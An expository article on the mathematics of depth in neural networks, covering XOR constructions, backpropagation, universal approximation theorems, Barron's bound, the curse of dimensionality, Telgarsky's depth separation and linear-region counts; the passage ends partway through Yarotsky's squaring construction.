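# Depth in neural networks and the computing power behind it

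## What is a deep neural network, and what does its depth measure?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and its output is another list, such as a score for each object the photograph might show. The network computes the output through a sequence of layers, each of which applies simple functions to the results of the layer before. A training procedure sets the constants from examples, so nobody has to specify by hand what distinguishes a cat from a dog.

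A deep neural network is one with many layers, though researchers have never agreed on how many it needs. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) calls a network deep if it has more than one hidden layer, meaning a layer whose outputs feed into further layers. Large language models have dozens of layers.

### Units, layers and parameters

The smallest part of a network is the unit. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function σ, the activation function, to the total:

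output = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

In the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958, σ is a threshold function that outputs 1 if the total is positive and 0 if not. A common choice today is ReLU, the function max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

A layer is a set of units side by side, and its width is the number of them. If the weights of a layer fill a matrix W, one row per unit, and its biases fill a vector b, the layer turns an input v into σ(Wv + b). A network composes such functions:

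f(x) = f_L(f_{L−1}(… f₂(f₁(x)) …)), where f_k(v) = σ_k(W_k v + b_k)

The depth is the number L of composed functions. The last function is the output layer, which often has no activation function or has one that turns scores into probabilities. The weights and biases are the network's parameters.

*Feedforward Neural Networks*, on artint.info, describes a network that reads handwritten digits from images of 784 pixels. Its depth is two, because it has one hidden layer of 512 ReLU units and an output layer of ten units, one per digit. The hidden layer has 784 × 512 weights and 512 biases, and the output layer has 512 × 10 weights and 10 biases, for a total of 407,050 parameters. Doubling the width of the hidden layer would add 407,040 parameters, while inserting a second hidden layer of 512 units would add 262,656. Parameter counts alone do not show which change is better, because a wider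 network and a deeper one can compute different functions.

### Why layers need a nonlinearity

Depth would count for nothing without the activation function. Suppose σ leaves every number as it is. Two layers in a row then give, as Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes it out,

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

which is a single layer with weight matrix W₂W₁ and bias W₂b₁ + b₂. The same step merges a third layer into the first two, and so on, so a hundred linear layers compute nothing that one could not. They may compute less. If one of the hundred has a single unit, everything the later layers receive is one number, and no later width restores what that bottleneck discarded.

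ReLU prevents the merger because it does not preserve addition. For example, ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) is 1, but ReLU(1 − 1) is 0. A ReLU unit's output is constant on one side of a line (or plane, or hyperplane) in its input space and slopes on the other, forming a hinge. A layer of these units bends the space along several hinges at once, and the next layer adds its own hinges to that bent space. Depth therefore measures how many times in succession a network can compute something new from its own intermediate results.

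### Exclusive-or by hand

The standard example is exclusive-or, or XOR: given two inputs that are each 0 or 1, return 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Two hidden ReLU units and a linear output are enough:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

| x₁ | x₂ | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

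The first unit outputs the number of ones in the input. The second outputs zero unless there are two ones, in which case the output layer subtracts twice the second unit's value.

*Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) explains a network of this kind geometrically. Before the activation, the two hidden units map the four inputs to only three points, (0, −1), (1, 0) and (2, 1), because both inputs with answer 1 land on (1, 0). The output layer has to separate (1, 0) from the other two points with a single straight cut, which is impossible while (1, 0) lies between them on a straight line. ReLU moves (0, −1) to (0, 0), so the three points no longer line up and a straight cut can isolate (1, 0).

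A network without a hidden layer has only one unit between the inputs and the answer, and its total is z(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. Whatever the weights,

z(1, 0) + z(0, 1) = w₁ + w₂ + 2b = z(0, 0) + z(1, 1)

Suppose σ never decreases, which is true of the threshold, ReLU and most activation functions in common use. Then the unit needs z(1, 0) > z(0, 0) to give a higher answer on (1, 0) than on (0, 0), and z(0, 1) > z(1, 1) to give a higher answer on (0, 1) than on (1, 1). Adding the two inequalities gives z(1, 0) + z(0, 1) > z(0, 0) + z(1, 1), which contradicts the equation. More units in the same layer would not help, since each would have the same restriction. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026), in *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, give a version of this proof for threshold units, credit the result to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons*, and add that the best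 such unit still gets one of the four cases wrong.

The impossibility depends on the condition on σ. A single unit whose activation function is the absolute value computes XOR as |x₁ − x₂|, and *Logical Activation Functions* (2021) describes purpose-built activations that also compute it without a hidden layer. The impossibility therefore applies only to a single layer of ordinary units, though some critics at the time took it as a limit on neural networks in general.

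### Training in outline

Nobody chooses weights by hand for a network of useful size. Training begins with random weights and a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is on the training examples. For K examples with inputs x⁽ᵏ⁾ and correct answers y⁽ᵏ⁾, a common loss is

J(θ) = (1/2K) Σₖ (f(x⁽ᵏ⁾; θ) − y⁽ᵏ⁾)²

where θ stands for all the parameters. Gradient descent then changes every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

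θᵢ → θᵢ − ε · ∂J/∂θᵢ

The constant ε is the learning rate. If it is small enough, each step lowers the loss by roughly ε times the sum of the squared derivatives. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, which takes far less computation than using them all. Hanada (2026) points out in *Deep Learning for Physicists* that the procedure can find only a local minimum, where every small change raises the loss, and that a better setting may exist elsewhere. Hanada also notes that the procedure needs activation functions with a usable slope. A threshold is flat on both sides of its jump, so its derivative there is zero and can't be used to choose which way to move.

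The remaining problem is to get the derivatives for weights buried many layers down. Backpropagation does this with the chain rule of calculus, one layer at a time from the output backwards. Take the XOR network with one constant wrong:

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + a·ReLU(w·x₁ + x₂ − 1), with w = 1 and a = −1 where the solution above has −2

On the input (1, 1) the hidden units give 2 and 1, so the output is 1 where it should be 0, and the loss on this example is ½. The derivative of the loss with respect to the output is the error itself, 1. The constant a multiplies a hidden value of 1, so its derivative is 1 × 1 = 1. The weight w is one layer further back, so its derivative is the product of the error (1), a (−1), the slope of ReLU at a positive number (1) and the input x₁ (1), which is −1. With ε = 0.1, a moves to −1.1 and w to 1.1, and the output on (1, 1) drops from 1 to 0.79. Gradient descent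 moved w even though it already had the value in the hand-made solution, because each step follows the steepest decrease in the error on the current examples.

In a deeper network the product has more factors, but two passes through the network are enough to compute the derivatives for every weight. The forward pass computes and stores each layer's output. The backward pass then carries an error term back from layer to layer, combining it with each layer's stored values to get that layer's derivatives. Early networks used the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped function, as a smooth threshold. Its slope never exceeds 0.25, as the textbook chapter *Multilayer Perceptrons* notes, whereas ReLU's slope is 0 or 1. Multiplying many small factors makes the derivatives for the first layers very small, a problem that ReLU and, later, residual connections (links that add a layer's input to its output)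 did much to relieve.

### Three kinds of layer

The layers described so far are fully connected, meaning each unit takes every output of the previous layer as input. This makes them general, but they require a lot of computation. For example, connecting 784 pixels to 512 units takes 401,408 weights.

A convolutional layer, the classic choice for images, connects each unit to a small patch of its input and uses the same weights at every position. A filter that reads 3 × 3 pixels of a grey-scale image has nine weights and one bias, however large the image is, and can detect the same feature anywhere in it.

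Most language models are built from transformer layers, which work on text split into tokens. Each token is a word or piece of a word, represented by a list of numbers. In each layer, attention first updates each token with a weighted average of information from other tokens, using weights that depend on the text. A small fully connected network then processes each token separately, using the same parameters for all of them.

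### Counting layers

Depth is the number of layers with weights between input and output, so a network with one hidden layer has depth two. Zhao and artint.info both count this way, but many others do not. Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, count only hidden layers, reasoning that these give a network its expressive power, and call the same network a one-layer network. Diagrams usually show the inputs as another column of circles, so *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) warns that a network of ℓ layers appears to have ℓ + 1 when drawn as a graph.

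Whether the input counts as a layer can change whether a statement about depth is true. *Contemporary machine learning* (2017), which counts the input, states that a two-layer network cannot solve XOR. Hanada solves XOR with two layers of perceptrons, not counting the input, so both claims are correct. In transformers, people usually count each pair of attention and small network as one layer, although a signal passes through several weight matrices in turn inside it. A forty-layer transformer and a forty-layer fully connected network therefore do not have the same depth in any strict sense.

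### Approximation, optimisation and generalisation

"Can a deep network do this?" is really three questions, and much confusion about depth comes from answering one and claiming another. Approximation is the question whether some setting of the weights brings the network close to the target function. Optimisation is the question whether training finds such a setting. Generalisation is the question whether the trained network is right on inputs it was not trained on. Zhao ties them together with the expected loss on fresh data, R. If F is the set of functions a network can compute, f̂ the one that training returns and f* the ideal predictor, then

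R(f̂) − R(f*) = [R(f̂) − inf R over F] + [inf R over F − R(f*)]

where "inf R over F" is the lowest expected loss that functions in F can approach. The second bracket is the approximation error. The first contains everything that can go wrong in optimisation and generalisation, and a theorem that makes the second bracket small, such as the universal approximation theorem, leaves the first untouched.

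Approximation and optimisation are different problems even in small networks. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar cite a 1992 result by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest that deciding whether a network with just two hidden threshold units can fit a given list of examples is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every case. This is a worst-case result, and training often goes well, but it may not find the solution a person would write down. artint.info gives a tidy two-unit network for the rule "if x then y else z", along with the results of training a network of the same shape on that rule. After 10,000 passes through the data, the trained network is within 1 per cent of the right answer on every input, but its weights, such as 2.47, −2.74 and 3.62, bear little resemblance to the tidy ones.

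Generalisation is usually measured on a test set, a group of examples not used in training. The digit-reading network above reached 98.4 per cent accuracy on its training images and 97.0 per cent on the test images. Fifteen further passes through the training data raised test accuracy to 97.7 per cent but made the test loss much worse, because the loss also rises with the network's confidence in its wrong answers.

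The four XOR training examples don't determine what a network computes on other inputs. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) reports that many runs of gradient descent with two hidden ReLU units produced six qualitatively different solutions. Two of the simplest are the formula in the table and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which is |x₁ − x₂|. They agree on all four training inputs, but at (0.75, 0.5) the first gives 0.75 and the second 0.25. *Copula Representations and Error Surface Projections for the Exclusive Or Problem* (2019) reports that small trained networks learned both kinds of solution, the first more often. If the inputs are the probabilities of two independent events, neither network gives the correct chance that exactly one event happens, which is 0.5.

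## What does the universal approximation theorem prove, and what does it leave out?

A network with two hidden units can compute XOR. The universal approximation theorem proves that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region to any accuracy short of perfection, if the layer can be as wide as necessary. The theorem proves that suitable weights exist, but it does not establish how many units are needed or whether training will find those weights.

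### The statement

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved the best-known version. Let f be a continuous function on the cube [0, 1]ᵈ, so that each of its d inputs lies between 0 and 1. Let σ be a continuous activation function that approaches 0 for very negative inputs and 1 for very positive ones, as the sigmoid does. Then for every error ε above zero there are a number of units N and a choice of weights for which

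G(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_N σ(w_N·x + b_N)

differs from f(x) by less than ε at every point of the cube.

The target function and the permitted error are chosen first, and the width N depends on both, so no single width is enough for every function. The theorem also sets no limit on the size of the weights.

*Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* (Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, 1989) proved the same for any compact (closed and bounded) set of inputs. Its activation function must rise from 0 to 1 without decreasing, but it may jump, as a threshold function does. Ken-ichi Funahashi published a similar result the same year, and Mukherjee and Talukdar note that the three proofs use quite different techniques.

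Before the universal approximation theorem, advocates of neural networks often cited a 1957 theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov, which shows how to build any continuous function exactly from additions and functions of one variable. Hornik and colleagues objected that Kolmogorov's construction needs a different, unknown one-variable function for each target. Practitioners instead choose one activation function in advance and add units until the fit is good enough.

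Cybenko's proof works by contradiction. It assumes that some continuous function cannot be approximated arbitrarily closely by such sums. A standard theorem of analysis then implies that the points of the cube can be given positive and negative weights, not all zero, so that the weighted average of every possible unit's output is zero. As a unit is made steeper, its output approaches 1 on one side of a flat cut through the cube and 0 on the other, so the weights on each side of every cut must add up to zero. Cybenko shows that this happens only if all the weights are zero, which is a contradiction. The proof shows that suitable network weights exist but doesn't show how to find them.

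The theorem needs a small adjustment for classification, because a function that jumps from "cat" to "dog" is not continuous. A continuous network must pass through intermediate values near the boundary, so it will get some points there wrong. Cybenko proved that the total volume of these points can be made as small as desired.

### Which activation functions work

If the activation function is a polynomial of degree k, a network with one hidden layer can output only polynomials of degree k or less, however wide it is, because adding and rescaling such polynomials never raises the degree. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, proved that networks with one hidden layer are universal if and only if their activation function is not a polynomial, provided that the function is piecewise continuous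 and bounded on every finite interval. This result covers ReLU, which the 1989 theorems do not cover directly because it grows without limit.

For a smooth σ and one input, the main step of the proof is short. Take the difference of two units with almost the same weight:

[σ((w + h)x + b) − σ(wx + b)] / h

As h shrinks, this approaches x·σ′(wx + b), which at w = 0 is x times the constant σ′(b). Repeating the step k times gives xᵏ times the k-th derivative of σ at b. Because σ is not a polynomial, for each k there is some b where that derivative is not zero. Sums of units can therefore approximate any power of x, and so any polynomial, as closely as desired. Polynomials can in turn approximate every continuous function on an interval. Leshno and colleagues extend this to activations with kinks and jumps by smoothing them first, and to several inputs by adding functions that each depend on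 one weighted sum of the inputs.

The bias is also essential. Without one, a layer of sine units computes only odd functions, whose value at −x is minus their value at x. No sum of such units comes close to the cosine on [−1, 1], although a single sine unit with bias π/2 equals it.

### Joining straight pieces

With ReLU and one input, the approximating network can be written down directly. Mark points 0 = t₀ < t₁ < … < t_N = 1, and join the target's values at those points with straight lines. If the successive slopes are m₁, …, m_N, the network is

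G(x) = f(0) + m₁·ReLU(x) + (m₂ − m₁)·ReLU(x − t₁) + … + (m_N − m_{N−1})·ReLU(x − t_{N−1})

Each hidden unit outputs zero until x passes its hinge, then changes the slope of the network's output to that of the next line segment. A function made of N segments therefore takes N hidden units. A continuous function on a closed interval varies very little over a short enough segment, so the network can approximate it to any desired accuracy by using enough segments.

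Take f(x) = x² with N equal pieces. The slopes are 1/N, 3/N, 5/N and so on, so every hinge after the first adds 2/N:

G(x) = (1/N)·ReLU(x) + (2/N)·[ReLU(x − 1/N) + … + ReLU(x − (N−1)/N)]

With four pieces, G(0.6) is 0.375, while the correct value is 0.36. On a piece from a to a + 1/N, the line exceeds the curve by (x − a)(a + 1/N − x). This error is largest in the middle of the piece, where it equals 1/(4N²). The maximum error is therefore 0.01 with five pieces, 0.0001 with 50, and 0.000001 with 500.

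Better weights reduce the number of units needed only a little. Lowering the whole function by half its maximum error leaves an error of 1/(8N²), so 354 pieces are enough for an error of one in a million. This is the smallest error N straight pieces can achieve, because at least one piece must have length 1/N or more, and the best line over an interval of length L misses x² by L²/8 somewhere. A hidden layer of ReLUs on one input makes at most one more piece than it has units, so a network with one such layer needs about as many units as pieces, whatever its weights. Deeper networks need fewer units because they can make many more pieces per unit.

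Smooth activation functions pay in a different way. Applying the differencing step twice gives

x² ≈ [σ(b + hx) + σ(b − hx) − 2σ(b)] / (h²σ″(b))

which takes only two hidden units and a constant. For the sigmoid, b ≈ −1.317 and h ≈ 0.00346 bring the error down to about one in a million, but both output weights are then about 866,000. The network adds two terms of roughly 183,000 each and subtracts 366,000 to get an answer between 0 and 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers of that size are 1/64 apart, so rounding destroys the accuracy. A count of units means little unless something also limits the weights.

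### The curse of dimensionality

In one dimension, the number of units needed depends on how smooth the target is. Mukherjee and Talukdar build a staircase from threshold units, which takes about C/ε units to reach an error of ε if the target's slope never exceeds C. For x², whose slope reaches 2, an error of one in a million would take about two million steps. With straight line segments, 500 are enough for the same error because the slope changes gradually.

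Adding inputs increases the required size much faster. A lookup table for a function of d inputs can be built by dividing the unit cube into cells of side δ and storing one value for each, which takes (1/δ)ᵈ cells. Zhao calculates that approximating a function whose slope never exceeds ρ to within ε takes on the order of (ρ/ε)ᵈ cells. This exponential growth is called the curse of dimensionality. With ten divisions per input, two inputs need 100 cells and ten inputs need ten billion.

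Smoothness reduces the exponent. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, summarises the classical theory: if the target has s derivatives of limited size, polynomials and similar methods with about mᵈ parameters reach an error of about m⁻ˢ. An error of ε therefore takes about ε^(−d/s) parameters. For one input and s = 2 this is ε^(−1/2), the same rate as in the x² example. For an error of 0.01, ignoring constants, it comes to:

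| Inputs d | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 2 |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 100 |
| 100 | 10²⁰⁰ | 10¹⁰⁰ | 10²⁰ |
| 784 | 10¹⁵⁶⁸ | 10⁷⁸⁴ | 10¹⁵⁷ |

The last row has as many inputs as the small images of handwritten digits in the previous section. The right-hand column also makes smoothness look more helpful than it is, because the constants can grow exponentially with d too. *Deep Network with Approximation Error Being Reciprocal of Width* (2020) notes this growth in several published bounds. One example is a theorem by Michael Kohler and Sophie Langer, which Mukherjee and Talukdar state in full. For ten inputs and s = 2, it guarantees an error proportional to M⁻⁴ with a layer width of at least 144 million times M¹⁰.

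A counting argument shows that depth cannot remove the curse of dimensionality for arbitrary functions. Suppose the cube is divided into K cells of side 2ε, and the target has a bump of height ε in each cell, pointing either up or down, with slope at most 1. There are 2ᴷ such functions, and any two differ by 2ε at the centre of some cell, so no single setting of a network's weights can approximate both with error below ε. If a network of fixed layout can be set to approximate any of these functions that closely, its weights must hold at least one bit per cell. For ten inputs and ε = 0.01, there are about 10¹⁷ cells, so the network needs about 3 × 10¹⁵ weights of 32 bits each, regardless of how they are divided among layers. A small network can succeed only if the target has more structure than a limit on its slope.

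### Barron's bound

Barron found one kind of structure that is enough. Write the target as a combination of waves of different frequencies, multiply the size of each wave by its frequency, and add up the results:

C_f = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω

where ω is a frequency and f̂(ω) the strength of the wave at that frequency. If C_f is finite, then for every n there is a network with one hidden layer of n sigmoidal units whose mean squared error over a ball of radius r is at most

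(2rC_f)² / n

The typical (root-mean-square) error is therefore at most 2rC_f/√n. If r = 1 and C_f = 10, then 40,000 units bring this bound down to 0.1 and 4 million to 0.01. The dimension d does not appear in the formula.

The proof uses random sampling. A function with finite C_f is an average over infinitely many suitably scaled units. Averaging n of these units, drawn at random, gives a mean squared error that falls as 1/n, just as the error of an opinion poll depends on how many people are polled and hardly at all on the size of the country. At least one possible draw must have an error no larger than the average, and the units in that draw form the network.

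This is possible because the hidden units can be adjusted to the target. Barron also proved that if n functions are fixed in advance and only their combination can vary, the squared error for the worst function in the class cannot fall faster than (1/n)^(2/d). At that rate, with d = 100 inputs, halving the error takes 2⁵⁰ times as many functions, while doubling the number of hidden units is enough to halve the bound on a network's error.

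The bound can still depend on the dimension through C_f. Having enough derivatives guarantees that C_f is finite, but not that it is small. Barron notes that C_f is typically exponential in d for functions that depend only on the distance from a central point. If C_f were 2⁵⁰ for a function of fifty inputs, the bound would guarantee a typical error of 0.1 only with about 5 × 10³² units. Fast oscillation also increases C_f. A wave with ten times the frequency has ten times the C_f, so the same guarantee requires a hundred times as many units.

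Barron lists many functions with a moderate C_f. For the Gaussian exp(−|x|²/2), C_f is at most √d, even though the function depends only on distance from the origin. Sums, products and many compositions of well-behaved functions also have a finite C_f, and Barron argues that scientists and engineers often build functions in this way. But the bound limits only the average error over the ball, so the error at an individual input can be much larger.

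### Narrow networks of unlimited depth

The classical theorems fix the depth at two and let the width grow. *The Expressive Power of Neural Networks* (Lu, Pu and colleagues, 2017) proved that ReLU networks only d + 4 units wide can approximate any integrable function of d inputs if their depth has no limit. The error here is the total difference between the network's output and the function over the whole input space.

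Their construction processes the lookup table one cell at a time. In every layer, d units carry the d original inputs forward, two store the running total from earlier cells, and two work on the current cell. Each cell takes 4d + 1 layers, so the curse of dimensionality now applies to depth instead of width: the number of layers grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With ten inputs and ten divisions per input, the network would be 14 units wide and about 400 billion layers deep.

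The same trade-off between width and depth appears in Kohler and Langer's theorem. In one version, the network reaches the target accuracy with width that grows as Mᵈ and depth that grows only as the logarithm of M. In the other, the width stays fixed and the depth grows as Mᵈ.

Below a certain width, no amount of depth helps. If the first hidden layer has fewer units than there are inputs, the input can move in some direction without changing any unit's total. The network's output is then constant along that direction, whatever the later layers do. For ReLU networks with d inputs that must keep the maximum error small on a bounded region, the exact minimum width is d + 1, a result that Mukherjee and Talukdar credit to Boris Hanin and Mark Sellke. *Minimum width for universal approximation using ReLU networks on compact domain* (2023) gives the minimum depth as exactly two for any activation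 function that is not a polynomial.

Wide shallow networks and narrow deep ones are therefore both universal, so universality gives no reason to prefer either. Any advantage of depth must lie in the number of units needed. Lu, Pu and colleagues took a first step in this comparison by studying the advantage of width. They proved that for each large enough k, there is a network of depth three and width 2k² that cannot be matched to arbitrary accuracy by any network of width at most k^1.5 and depth at most k + 2 whose weights stay within a fixed limit. A narrower network can therefore need more layers, but the number they proved necessary grows only as a power of k. In small experiments, moderately deeper and narrower networks came close to matching randomly chosen wide ones. For example, with one input, networks of width 34 and depth seven approximated networks of width 50 and depth three with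 an average squared error of 0.0013.

### From existence to use

Hornik and colleagues concluded that any failure of a network in practice must come from inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or a target that the inputs do not fully determine. This is correct, but these three causes cover almost everything that goes wrong.

The universal approximation theorem does not give the number of units a network needs. Cybenko suspected that most approximation problems would require "astronomical numbers of terms", and the counting argument confirms this for functions with no special structure. No universality theorem can establish whether a particular task has such structure.

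Cybenko's proof provides no method for finding the weights, and the lookup-table constructions require knowing the target function already. Barron's bound comes with a procedure that adds one unit at a time and keeps the 1/n rate, but each step requires searching for a nearly optimal unit. In 1993 Barron knew of no algorithm that provably completes the task in time that grows only polynomially with the number of inputs.

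The theorem also treats the target as known everywhere, while a learner sees only a finite number of examples. Hornik and colleagues proved that n hidden units can fit any n distinct examples exactly, whatever the answers are. A perfect fit to a thousand examples by a thousand units is therefore always possible, even if the answers are random, and it is no evidence that the network is right elsewhere. Barron put numbers on the trade-off. For a network fitted to N noisy examples, the expected squared error is at most a constant times

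C_f²/n + (nd/N)·log N

Adding units lowers the first term and raises the second. With the best choice of n, the bound falls roughly as 1/√N, so halving it takes about four times as much data.

Finally, the guarantee applies only within the domain. The network of 500 straight pieces matches x² to within one millionth everywhere between 0 and 1. Beyond 1 it has no more hinges, so it continues along its last slope, 1.998. At x = 2 it gives 2.998 instead of 4, and at x = 10 it gives about 19 instead of 100.

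## How can extra layers save exponentially many units?

With one input and one hidden layer, a network needs about one ReLU unit for each straight piece of its graph. A deeper network can need far fewer units for the same number of pieces. If the first layer gives the same output at several different inputs, whatever the next layer computes from that output appears at all of those inputs, so the number of pieces multiplies across layers instead of adding up.

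### Folding an interval

The standard example is the triangle map, which takes two hidden units:

g(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2), for x between 0 and 1

The second unit outputs zero up to x = 1/2, so g(x) = 2x there. Beyond 1/2, it changes the slope from 2 to −2, so g(x) = 2 − 2x. The graph rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0.

A second copy of g can take g(x) as its input. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, g(x) rises from 0 to 1, and the second copy's output traces a complete triangle. As x goes from 1/2 to 1, g(x) falls from 1 to 0, and the output traces the same triangle in reverse. The result has two peaks and four straight pieces. Each further copy doubles both numbers, so k copies make a sawtooth with 2ᵏ pieces. Ten copies make 1,024 pieces with 20 hidden units, while a single hidden layer needs at least 1,023 units to make that many.

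The copies fit together without extra units because the subtraction in g is a weighted sum that the next layer can include in its weights. The deep network has 61 parameters, and the wide one has 3,070.

Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues describe this process as folding in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014). The first layer sends 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.6, and it sends 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.4. The next layer sends 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.8, so four inputs now share one value. Similarly, a strip of paper folded in half ten times is 1,024 sheets thick, so one pinhole through the stack makes 1,024 holes. The drawback is that once two inputs share a value, every later layer treats them alike unless other units carry the difference forward.

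### Depth separation

A shallow network might still come close to the sawtooth without drawing every piece. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, proved that it cannot. For every whole number k ≥ 1 and every number of inputs d ≥ 1, there is a function f, computed by a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers, 3k³ + 12 units and d + 4 distinct parameters, for which

∫ |f(x) − h(x)| dx ≥ 1/64 (integrated over the cube [0, 1]ᵈ)

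whenever h is a function computed by a ReLU network with at most k layers and at most 2ᵏ units. A result of this kind is called a depth separation. The function f applies the triangle map k³ + 4 times to the first input and ignores the others. Telgarsky puts an extra ReLU around each copy, which is why a copy takes three units and two layers.

The theorem holds for small k but doesn't show that depth saves units there. At k = 10 the deep network has 3,012 units, while the theorem covers only shallow networks with up to 1,024. The deep network is smaller than the largest shallow networks covered only from k = 13 on, and at k = 13 it has 4,402 layers. The exponent is 3 because the theorem also covers other kinds of unit, such as those that compute maxima or polynomials. For ReLU alone, Zhao gives a version with L² + 2 copies, in which networks of depth at most L with up to 2ᴸ units have an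 error of at least 1/32. At L = 10, the deep network needs 204 hidden units, and a network of depth ten has at least that error even with 1,024 units.

The proof begins by limiting the number of pieces a network can make. Suppose the output of every unit in a layer of m units has at most p pieces. A unit in the next layer adds up m such functions, which gives at most mp pieces, and its ReLU can cut each piece in two where the sum crosses zero. Each layer therefore multiplies the number of pieces by at most 2m. A network with H hidden layers and U hidden units in total can make at most (2U/H)ᴴ pieces, where the depth H is the exponent and the average width U/H appears only in the base.

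Composing 100 copies of the triangle map gives a sawtooth with 2¹⁰⁰ pieces. For this sawtooth, the middle column of the table gives the fewest units this limit allows, except in the last row, which gives the exact minimum for one hidden layer, one unit fewer than the number of pieces. The right-hand column uses a construction from Montúfar and colleagues in which a layer of p units folds the interval into p parts at once, so fewer, wider layers compute the same sawtooth.

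| Hidden layers | Units needed, at least | Units that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 50 | 100 | 200 |
| 20 | 320 | 640 |
| 10 | 5,120 | 10,240 |
| 5 | 2.6 million | 5.2 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| 1 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

Reducing a network from 100 layers to 50 doesn't increase the number of units it needs, and reducing it to 20 layers roughly triples that number. The number becomes enormous only when very few layers are left.

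The remaining step is to show that a network with too few pieces is wrong by a fixed amount, wherever the pieces lie. A horizontal line at height 1/2 crosses each of the sawtooth's 2ᴷ pieces once, dividing the interval into 2ᴷ + 1 stretches on which the sawtooth is alternately below and above 1/2. The shallow network's output also crosses the line at most once per piece, so if it has few enough pieces, it makes at most a quarter as many stretches as the sawtooth.

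While the shallow network's output stays on one side of the line, the sawtooth keeps alternating, so the two are on opposite sides about half the time. Excluding the stretches where the shallow network's output crosses the line, Telgarsky finds that the two are on opposite sides throughout at least a quarter of the sawtooth's stretches. On each of these, the gap between the two functions is at least the gap between the sawtooth and the line. The region between the sawtooth and the line is a triangle of width 2⁻ᴷ and height 1/2, with area 2⁻ᴷ/4. A quarter of 2ᴷ such triangles have a total area of about 1/16, and Telgarsky, counting more cautiously, gets 1/64.

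The theorem assumes exact arithmetic. Each copy of the triangle map doubles the distance between neighbouring inputs, so in the example with L = 10, the output after 102 copies depends on about the thirty-first decimal digit of the input. In 32-bit arithmetic, every number between 1/2 and 1 reaches exactly 0 by the 25th copy, and the network would output zero almost everywhere. The theorem proves that depth can save exponentially many units, but it uses a function that varies on a scale much finer than any measurement. The smaller comparison, 20 units against 1,023, avoids this problem.

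### Counting linear regions

With several inputs, the straight pieces become linear regions: connected parts of the input space, as large as possible, on which the network's output is linear. For d inputs and one hidden layer of n ReLU units, the largest possible number of regions is

R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j units out of n. With one input this is n + 1. For L hidden layers of n units each, with n at least d, Montúfar and colleagues proved that the largest possible number is at least

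⌊n/d⌋^(d(L−1)) · R(n, d)

where ⌊n/d⌋ is n/d rounded down. The last layer makes R(n, d) regions, and the folds in the layers before it copy them. With two inputs and 40 units, one hidden layer can make at most 821 regions, whereas four layers of ten can make at least 875,000. No arrangement of N units can make more than 2ᴺ, because each region has its own pattern of units switched on and off.

These numbers are upper limits on complexity. A network cannot exactly compute a function that has more regions than the network can make, and the separation proof relies on a limit of this kind. But a network that can make enough regions may still fail to compute the function because it cannot put them in the right places.

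A network also needs suitable weights to reach such high counts. Montúfar and colleagues point out that small changes to those weights preserve the regions, so random weights have some chance, though perhaps a tiny one, of producing as many. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) notes that Boris Hanin and David Rolnick later bounded the average number of regions instead of the maximum.

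The pieces of a folded network also depend on one another. In a single wide layer, each unit changes the slope at one point, independently of the other units. In the folded network, 61 parameters determine all 1,024 pieces. If those parameters are stored as 32-bit numbers, they can take at most 2¹⁹⁵² different settings, but there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to label 10,000 points as 0 or 1. The network therefore cannot fit most of those labellings, however many pieces it has.

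Telgarsky proves more generally that if a network's layout is fixed and enough points are labelled at random, then with high probability every choice of weights gets at least a quarter of the labels wrong. The number of points needed grows roughly as the number of parameters times the square of the depth. Montúfar and colleagues suggest that this rigidity may help deep networks to generalise. That is plausible only where the target function repeats itself in much the same way as the network does.

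### Squaring a number by folding

Few tasks call for a sawtooth, but sawtooths are useful parts for building other functions. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, uses them to compute a square:

x² = x − g₁(x)/4 − g₂(x)/16 − g₃(x)/64 − …

Here g₁ is the triangle map, g₂ is the triangle map applied twice, and so on.

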